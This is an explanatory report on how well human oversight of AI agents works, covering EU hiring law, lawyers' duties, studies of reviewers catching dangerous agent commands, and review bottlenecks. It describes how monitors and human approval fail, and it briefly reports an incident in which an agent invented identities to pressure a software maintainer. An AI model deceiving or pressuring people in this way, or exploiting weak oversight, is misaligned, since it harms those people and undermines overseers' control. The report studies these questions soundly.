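Article 22 gives the rights to human intervention and to contest the result only to people subject to solely automated decisions. If a recruiter has a small but real influence on the decision, the rejected applicant loses those rights under Article 22, even though the agent did most of the work.

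Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that they would make Article 22 weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise draft among member states had dropped the change. The Council, which represents those states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported four days later that Parliament did not yet have one. The current article remains in force until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

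### Lawyers who sign what an AI drafted

An American lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, whoever or whatever wrote the draft. The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states adapt for their own lawyers, applied this principle to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's abilities and limits, and they remain responsible for work that calls for professional judgement.

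The opinion lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read every contract if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate. Lawyers have less leeway with citations in court filings, because they must not make false statements of law to a court.

Courts have punished lawyers who did not check citations produced by AI. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), eight of the nine cases cited in a filing did not exist. A federal judge in Wyoming fined the lawyer who had used the AI tool $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge also fined two colleagues whose signatures were on the filing $1,000 each. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines were not deterring such conduct. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers over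 invented citations and disqualified them from the case.

These cases show that courts will hold a signatory responsible, but not how well the duty prevents errors, since nobody knows how many bad citations lawyers removed before filing. Invented citations are also unusually easy to catch, because a lawyer can look up a case in a minute or two and the opposing side has a strong reason to do so. Nobody has a similar incentive to check whether an employer's agent wrongly rejected an applicant.

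### One employer and 1,000 applications

Suppose an employer in the EU receives 1,000 applications for a group of jobs. Its agent reads them, scores each applicant, passes 200 to a recruiter and proposes to reject the other 800. The table shows what each rule requires of the employer.

| Rule | What it asks of the employer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, in force | Give a person real influence over rejections, or rely on an exception and let applicants contest the result | How much influence is enough |
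| SCHUFA ruling, in force | If an outside supplier provides the scores, check whether the scoring is itself a restricted decision | How closely outcomes must follow the score |
| AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 | Mainly binds the provider; the employer carries out the oversight measures assigned to it | Whether anyone must read each application |
| AI Act Article 26, from December 2027 | Appoint competent overseers with authority, monitor the agent, keep logs and tell applicants about it | How much training, and how many cases per overseer |

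At three minutes each, the recruiter would need 40 hours to read the 800 rejected applications. If the company gives her four hours, she has 18 seconds for each. She might be able to overrule the agent, but it would be hard to argue that she had considered all the relevant data.

Calling the agent's output a ranking doesn't solve the problem. If the recruiter reads only the top 200, the agent has in effect rejected everyone else.

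The company could instead argue that automated rejection is necessary for entering into a contract. Data protection authorities have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applicants might need an automated first sift, but a company with 1,000 has a much weaker case. If the exception applied, the company would have to offer human intervention. If 5% of the rejected applicants asked for it, the recruiter would have 40 applications to read, which would take two hours. She could read those properly, but applicants who didn't know they could ask would get no review.

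A company that uses a general-purpose agent to screen applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 of the AI Act, and would then have to meet Article 14 itself. IAPP warns that "it is just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis, because classification depends on the system's purpose and how the company uses it.

A rejected applicant may also be entitled to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* describes a right to learn a high-risk system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions that a person made with the system's help. The right does not oblige the employer to reconsider. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the provisions classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that an applicant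 could get much from it today.

### Can people do what the rules assume?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that most wrongly assume people will notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. The research Green reviews suggests that people are generally bad at this: they defer to poor advice, and when they override the algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases.

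If that is right, a rule requiring oversight can do harm. An agency can answer concerns about a flawed system by pointing to the official who checks its results, which makes the system easier to adopt. When something goes wrong, blame shifts from the agency and the supplier to that official, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

Michigan's fraud system supports Green's argument. The state tried to fix it by involving a person in every finding, although 44% of the earlier findings that involved a person had been wrong.

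Green would require an agency to justify why an algorithm is suitable for a decision, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using the algorithm. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Banks already have to validate their models, though under rules written for a different purpose.

The argument is strongest where a reviewer is the main protection against mistakes. How far it applies to a particular agent depends on measured catch rates, which vary widely. Public approval also makes more sense for a benefits agency than for a private company filling jobs. The company could still test its recruiters on past applications before letting the agent reject anyone, much as the American Bar Association's opinion lets lawyers test a tool on a smaller set of contracts.

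One reply to Green is that oversight is useful even when the overseer misses most errors, because it gives affected people somebody to turn to. In OQ's case, SCHUFA referred her to the lenders, who could not have explained the score. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge a wrong decision if they do not know why it was made.

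This is a good reason to name a responsible person, but it doesn't support the assumption that Green criticises. The person who hears a challenge can work after the decision, with new information from the applicant and only the contested cases to read, which is quite different from approving 800 rejections in an afternoon. That person also needs the power to reverse a decision, which Article 26 gives only indirectly, by requiring that overseers have "authority". Many rejected applicants will never suspect an error, so an employer that relied on challenges alone would leave most wrongful rejections in place.

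## How often do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Measured catch rates range from about one in seven mistakes to almost nine in ten. They depend heavily on how common the mistakes are and whether the reviewer is looking for them. The lowest rate comes from the study closest to everyday work with agents. Anthropic published that study in August 2026, when it announced that a checker would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code.

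### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

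The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated checker, a model that screens each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The checker blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the checker allowed.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
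| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the checker could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the checker alone. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, pointed out that the checker let 11% of the commands through, and the testers approved nearly all of those.

People added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the checker. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed. At their overall rate, they would have stopped about 16. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Perhaps commands that look harmless to a model also tend to look harmless to a person.

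The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains part of the drop. But each session contained only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts when the command appeared may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

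The 13.6% figure has several limitations. The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more closely. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Every mistake was an obviously dangerous command shown by itself, so we can't tell how many people would spot a subtle bug or a refund of the wrong amount. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic sells the product that contains the checker and used the experiment to justify making it the default.

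With this many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether people behave the same way in their own work.

Anthropic has some evidence on this from real sessions in May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. A model graded the harm, and "serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users had chosen their own mode. If people prefer manual approval for riskier work, the same gap could appear even if both checks were equally good.

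### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to the same announcement. In March, Anthropic had given a figure of 93%.

Such rates can't by themselves show that people click by reflex, as Anthropic suspects, because most commands are safe. If 10 out of 10,000 prompts concern a dangerous action, a perfect reviewer would reject those 10 and approve the other 99.9%, which is more than real users approve. Users who approve 97% reject 300 prompts, at least 290 of them for safe actions, perhaps because they wanted the job done differently. The 300 rejections could include all 10 dangerous actions or none of them, so a 97% approval rate is compatible with any catch rate from zero to 100%. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which actions were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

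Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. At some point, 62% had switched off prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Prompts were off from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

Some of these rules were sensible. A rule that lets an agent run harmless tests leaves the user with fewer prompts, and the remaining ones deserve more attention. But many of the rules were far broader. One that allows any Python program, for instance, allows almost anything, since the program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

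### Why people miss rare mistakes

People catch far more dangerous commands when they expect them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, studied a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player stopped about two thirds of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the machine, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86% of commands that were also clearly dangerous.

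Most players could evidently recognise a bad command, but they knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. A tester in Anthropic's experiment had no particular reason to expect any. Vigilance in the game also led some players to block many safe commands. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

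People who search for something rare miss it more often than people who search for something common, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The finding comes from research on visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that miss rates have risen from 10% to 30–40% in experiments that changed only how often the target appeared. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which misses increased fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists studies that found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and describes it as hard to reduce.

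Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 results from 29 publications to see what changes when targets become rare. They found that people demanded much more evidence before reporting a target, but found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from harmless objects.

A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each action gives a reviewer an impression of danger, which averages −1 for safe actions and +1 for dangerous ones, with a normal spread of one standard deviation around each average. The reviewer rejects every action whose impression is above some threshold. If a share p of the actions are dangerous, the threshold that makes the most decisions correct is

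ln((1 − p) / p) / 2

When half of the actions are dangerous, this threshold is 0, and the reviewer catches 84% of the dangerous actions and rejects 16% of the safe ones. When 1% are dangerous, the threshold rises to about 2.3. With the same ability, the reviewer now catches about 10% of the dangerous actions and rejects only 0.05% of the safe ones. A reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore miss about nine in ten dangerous actions when they are this rare.

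That threshold makes sense only if a missed mistake does no more harm than a false alarm. If it does k times as much harm, the best threshold is ln((1 − p) / (k × p)) / 2. With p at 1% and k at 99, the threshold returns to 0 and the reviewer should again catch 84% of mistakes. A deleted database does far more than 99 times as much harm as one unnecessary rejection, so reviewers should reject suspicious commands much more readily than they are inclined to after a long run of safe ones. People in the search experiments generally moved their threshold less than the model predicts.

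Feedback seems to make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after each trial whether they had been right. A person who supervises an agent gets a rough version of this feedback when an approved command runs and nothing bad happens. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to have more extreme results, which can be a sign of publication bias.

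Another explanation is that people stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays each. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

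The two explanations suggest different remedies. A reviewer whose threshold is too high could lower it after learning how much harm a missed mistake can do, but that knowledge does little to help a reviewer whose attention has wandered. Both explanations could be true, and neither comes from research on agents. Finding a letter on a screen is much simpler than reading a shell command, so these experiments give a reason to expect that reviewers will miss mistakes, but they don't predict how many.

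### When the advice is wrong

A reviewer often sees the agent's recommendation, and sometimes a fluent argument for it, before forming an opinion. Medical researchers have tested what happens when that recommendation is wrong.

In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half, chosen at random, received the original advice, and the rest received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which advice a doctor had received scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% for doctors given the original advice and 73.3% for those given the advice with errors. The doctors' first-choice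 diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% in the group given errors.

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because the second group received wrong advice in only three of its six cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the 14.4-point gap in first-choice diagnoses comes entirely from the cases with wrong advice, where it would be about 29 points. Doctors would then have been right in about 62% of those cases, or about 54% using the trial's adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

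Even that figure only approximates a catch rate, because doctors who never opened the advice had no error to catch. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The errors were also far more common than they would be in a system a hospital had chosen to use.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists did worse. The 27 participants rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group rated 19.8% correctly and the most experienced group 45.5%. The incorrect ratings included any mistakes the radiologists made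 on their own, as well as those made by following the suggestion.

A good agent builds trust over hundreds of cases, just as the ten correct suggestions did. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with a better AI system read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Less careful review can therefore offset some or all of an agent's improvement. If an agent's error rate falls from 2% to 1% but the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, the share of cases with an uncaught error stays at 0.4%.

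### How developers check an agent's work

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents every week for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers knew that agents make mistakes, but most rarely watched one while it worked. They put their effort into planning beforehand and review afterwards, and they used four shortcuts to save time in review.

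The developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, a habit that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. They also skimmed the agent's explanations, summaries and code for anything odd, which catches a missing file but not a small error in an otherwise reasonable function.

Many participants trusted code that passed its tests. This is probably the most defensible of the shortcuts, because tests run the program rather than relying on the agent's description of it. But tests catch only the errors someone thought to test for, and an agent that misunderstood the task may write tests with the same misunderstanding. One participant thought people could stop reading the code entirely if they took full responsibility for the tests.

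Lastly, developers deferred to the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit". Someone so new to the language could hardly have recognised a mistake specific to Go. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed, although both can make the same mistake.

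Some developers reviewed differently. One read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes, where a mistake would do little harm. Several found repeated review tiring because an agent may change other parts of the program when it fixes one problem, so the developer has to read everything again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. Their study explains how mistakes might get through but doesn't measure how many do. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, and longer tasks would make each of these shortcuts riskier.

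### Do people and AI do better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI systems, published between 2020 and 2023, before agents became common. To compare results from different tasks, they expressed differences in units of standard deviation, using a statistic called Hedges' g.

On average, a person and an AI system together did better than the person alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second figure puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of results from the better one working alone.

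Results varied widely around the average. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* highlights relative ability as the decisive factor. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse than the system working alone (g = −0.54). According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), combinations also lost performance in decision tasks and gained it in content-creation tasks. The same summary reports no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

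Newer systems haven't changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and pool 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Performance was better when people and AI divided the work. Effects varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, so the averages are a poor guide to any one task.

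When either a person or a checker can stop an action, the two together must catch at least as many mistakes as the better one alone, so adding a reviewer does not usually lower the catch rate. That is why the combination in Anthropic's experiment came out slightly ahead, at 89.6% against 89%. However, using both also raises more false alarms.

The catch rate can fall if users can overrule the checker. When Claude Code's checker blocks an action, the agent sometimes asks the user for permission to go ahead. If users answered all such requests as the testers answered their prompts, only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have stayed blocked. That is a worst case, since users would probably read a warning about a blocked action more carefully than a routine prompt.

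### Which tasks the evidence covers

The studies defined success differently, so the figures in the table are not strictly comparable, but they show that the range of tasks is narrow.

| Source | What people checked | How common mistakes or targets were | Share caught or answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Permission prompts in a coding study | One per session | 13.6% |
| Wauters | An agent's commands in a game | About 34% | About 66% |
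| *Augmentation or erosion?* | Mammograms with a suggested rating | 12 of 40 | 20–46%, depending on experience |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Written medical cases with advice | 3 of 6 | About 54–62%, estimated above |
| Caruso and colleagues | Images with a rare target | Mostly 2–5% | Often 60–70%, against 90% for common targets |

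Only the coding study and the game involved an agent's actions, and in both these were computer commands. None of these studies covers a worker who approves refunds, a recruiter who checks rejected applications, or an engineer who reads a finished change to a program. A refund worker answers many similar prompts, as Anthropic's testers did, but can compare the amount with an order and a written policy. A worker who opens the order might therefore find mistakes much easier to catch.

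### Is the reviewer or the request at fault?

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that keeping a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard", according to The Next Web. He compared reviewers with emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false ones. He said people asked to approve an agent's actions would likewise do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one.

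Brandwine would instead hold a person accountable for the agent without asking them to approve each step. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs show that an agent acted on behalf of a named employee. Whoever deployed the agent is responsible if it causes an outage, which gives employees a reason to set up agents carefully. This doesn't stop a bad action once the agent has started, so Amazon also limits each agent's permissions.

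Others agree that people approve requests less carefully over time but blame the way companies ask for approval. *"Ask the User to Approve" Is Not a Security Control* (Darinor, 2026), a post on a security blog, describes users who consider a prompt carefully on Monday and approve it by reflex by Wednesday. Darinor attributes this to the design rather than laziness, because users had to make the same judgement fifty times a day with almost no sign of which case mattered. Darinor would save human review for the actions that could do the most damage and enforce the other limits in code.

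Neely (2026), a governance adviser, attributes failures of human review to the information reviewers are shown, in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*. Neely discusses the AISI incident, in which the agent invented identities and used them to press a software maintainer to accept its change. An approver in the maintainer's position needs facts beyond the agent's own account.

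Some experimental evidence suggests that design matters. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The true gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and part of it may have come from the other models spotting errors rather than from the doctors being more vigilant.

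Brandwine's claim is well supported for long series of similar prompts about single actions. A better screen may raise the catch rate, but the low-prevalence effect persists even in trained screeners whose job is to look for rare threats. The claim is much less certain for other kinds of review, which Amazon still uses. After a series of incidents linked to AI-assisted changes, the company added reviews by senior engineers, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that its root cause was an engineer following inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer who reads one proposed change has more context, and probably more time, than somebody answering a fiftieth prompt, but could also trust the same outdated page.

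## When does human review become the bottleneck?

Adding a second reader, as Amazon did after its incidents, takes time as well as money, because work waits until someone is free to read it. Review becomes a bottleneck when agents produce work faster than people can check it, though long delays begin well before that point. Organisations rarely let work pile up for long. In the best-documented case, a software company instead sent a smaller share of its changes to human reviewers, who also left written comments on a smaller share.

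### How a review queue grows

Suppose a worker at the online shop reviews 12 refunds an hour on average, or one every five minutes, and that r refunds arrive each hour at random moments. Let W be the average time in hours from a refund's arrival to the worker's decision. The average number of refunds on the worker's desk is then r × W, a result known as Little's law. A new refund finds that many ahead of it, on average. Each of them takes 1/12 of an hour, and so does the new one:

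W = (r × W + 1) / 12

Solving for W gives:

W = 1 / (12 − r)

| Refunds arriving per hour | Share of the worker's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 8 | 67% | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours |
| 12 | 100% | No limit |

Going from 8 to 11 refunds an hour adds 38% to the workload but quadruples the delay. At 12, refunds arrive as fast as the worker can decide them, so time lost in quiet spells is never made up and the delay keeps growing. At 15, the pile grows by three an hour, leaving about 24 refunds undecided at the end of the day.

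The formula assumes that review times vary a lot, with some refunds taking seconds and others 20 minutes. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average delay at 11 arrivals an hour would be about 33 minutes instead of 60. But delays can also be longer than the formula predicts, because agents' work often arrives in bursts. An agent that runs overnight might leave 400 refunds for review at nine in the morning, and the last of them would wait more than 33 working hours.

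Reviewers can deliver decisions sooner if they share a queue. When two workers have separate queues, each receiving 11 refunds an hour, a refund is decided an hour after it arrives, on average. If they share one queue of 22 an hour, the average falls to about 31 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog.

By the same arithmetic, skimming can cut delays sharply. If the worker facing 11 refunds an hour cuts the average review from five minutes to four, capacity rises to 15 an hour and the average time to a decision falls from an hour to 15 minutes. A manager who tracks delays will see a large improvement. If the worker saved that minute by not opening the photograph, the catch rate may have fallen too, but nobody will notice unless someone measures it.

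With permission prompts, the queue can't grow forever, because an agent waiting for an answer makes no further requests. Agents stand idle instead. If an agent works for 15 minutes and then needs five minutes of a person's attention, one person can keep at most four agents busy. A fifth agent adds waiting time but no output, because the person can still handle only 12 requests an hour.

### A ceiling on speed

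A second calculation, known in computing as Amdahl's law, gives the most that faster agents can achieve if review stays the same. Suppose a job used to take a developer five hours, four to write a program and one to check it. If an agent makes the writing instant, the job still takes an hour, so the developer can do at most five times as many jobs. In general, if review was a share s of the work and agents make the rest k times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

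1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

If human review takes 20% of the original time (s = 20%) and doesn't speed up, an agent that writes ten times faster makes the whole job about 3.6 times faster. Even an infinitely fast agent would make it only five times faster.

The limit on the speedup depends on how long checking takes. A developer who has not written the code may need two hours to check it, which lowers the limit to 2.5 times. Better tests might cut the check to half an hour and raise the limit to ten times.

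The calculation also assumes that the four hours saved on writing go into reviewing more jobs. In many companies, only some staff are qualified or allowed to approve a change. If those people keep their other duties, agents can speed up everyone else's work without raising the number of changes the company can properly check.

### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of its own workforce based on employment records, usage logs, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported that by August, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. They concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for agent output.

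The six-to-one figure measures how long agents ran and is weak evidence of how much they achieved. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), a summary of the study, explains that Anthropic compared the agents' running time, excluding waits longer than 30 minutes, with an assumed 40-hour week for each employee. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary in Korean, adds that Anthropic also counted the hours of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts. An employee whose agent runs ten helpers for an hour therefore adds ten agent hours.

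Agents can also write more than a person has time to read. Wilmers and colleagues converted each team's weekly agent output into reading time, assuming 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results as 12 hours for marketing and communications, 26 for legal and policy staff, 43 for finance and accounting, and 424 for engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading would get through about 9% of the engineering and research output.

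But nobody needs to read all of a coding agent's output. It includes abandoned attempts and running commentary, and an engineer can often judge the final change from a small part of it. The 424 hours rule out reading everything as a safeguard, but they don't show how much reading a good review would take.

Employees responded partly by building tools to manage their agents. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) estimates that such "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of interactive Claude sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. It includes writing reusable instructions, planning work for several agents, having one agent review another, and setting up monitoring. An automated classifier produced the estimates from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. They measure the share of sessions, not working hours, and some of this work should reduce later supervision.

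Even so, in a survey in April, a fifth of the answers to an open question about daily work described a shift from doing the work to managing Claudes. One employee spoke of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Another, whom Hochstein quotes, compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for help with a bleeding finger. The queue formula treats every item as equally important, so it leaves out the time a person spends working out which request to answer first.

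### What waiting time measures

About 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions at Anthropic was spent waiting for a person. That figure alone doesn't show that review was a bottleneck, because two different situations could produce it. Suppose an agent works for 15 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention. If one person runs 15 of these agents, each gets its turn every 75 minutes and spends 60 of them, or 80%, waiting for or receiving attention. That person is fully occupied. A person who runs a single agent and answers it after an hour also produces 80%, but may have spent that hour on something other than review.

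Sessions that people leave open overnight push the figure up further. In SyFI TraceLab, which analyses records of coding sessions, waiting for the person made up 91.6% of session time. The median wait was 1.4 minutes, but the average was 39.5 minutes because 1% of waits lasted more than 11 hours. Waits of over an hour accounted for about 90% of all waiting time. Capping each wait at one hour reduced the person's share of session time to 64.3%.

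Even 64.3% overstates the burden of review, because a 20-minute wait may include a meeting, or time the user spends deciding what to ask for next, which the agent can't do for them.

An idle agent is also much cheaper than an idle employee because it draws no salary. A delay matters only if it holds up something valuable. Hochstein points out that the Anthropic study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. A company that hurried its staff to cut the 80% could keep its agents busier but make worse decisions.

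A better measure would count only finished work waiting for a decision during working hours, and record how much harm each hour of delay does. By that measure, a security fix left unread for a morning matters more than 50 idle sessions nobody needs until next week.

### When developers doubled their output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

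The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI and can't say how much of the rest AI caused.

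The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The table scales the counts so that the earlier volume is 100 pull requests. The counts are approximate because they combine the study's separate figures for volume and for the share of changes that got each kind of review.

| | Earlier share | Later share | Earlier count | Later count |
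|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more changes than ever, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with a written comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Careful reading seems to have been the scarce resource, and individual reviewers did not do more of it under pressure. However, a reviewer can read a good change carefully and approve it without a comment.

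AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They attracted slightly more comments but did not need more rounds of revision. He et al. interpret this as work piling up for reviewers whose capacity had not grown.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one did not rise. This is the most important result for deciding how much human review to keep, and it has at least three possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Human review may never have caught many of the errors that lead a team to undo a change. Or the damage may take longer to appear, for example as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. He et al. found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss many defects and outages, so they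 can't rule out a slower decline.

Anthropic found a similar result. Dominguez reports that its engineers removed or undid agent-written code as often as code they had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the program. Again, though, engineers may give agents the safer tasks, and they don't undo code because of errors nobody has noticed.

Public projects show a less uniform change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use received a formal review from another person, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor appropriate weight, so a few very active people probably account for it. Among "fleet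 operators", who automate heavily, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so automation can't explain the whole difference from other contributors.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to an MIT Sloan article from September. A backlog of unreviewed changes could explain the gap between coding and releases, since a change has to pass review before release, but these findings don't establish that it does.

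But many other things could also explain this. Somebody has to decide what to build, test it with the rest of the product, write the documentation and choose a release date. A team that releases every month may simply put more into each release. Some of the extra code may also have been worth little, which would explain why users didn't download more. The comparison shows that coding speed was not the main limit on releases, but it doesn't show what was. To find out, a company would have to record how long each change spends at every stage from the first line of code to the release.

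By contrast, at the company that He and colleagues studied, 85% of pull requests still went through at the end, down only slightly from 91%. Review could have held up work there, and managers reduced the human part of the review. Neither study measures whether customers got more out of the software.

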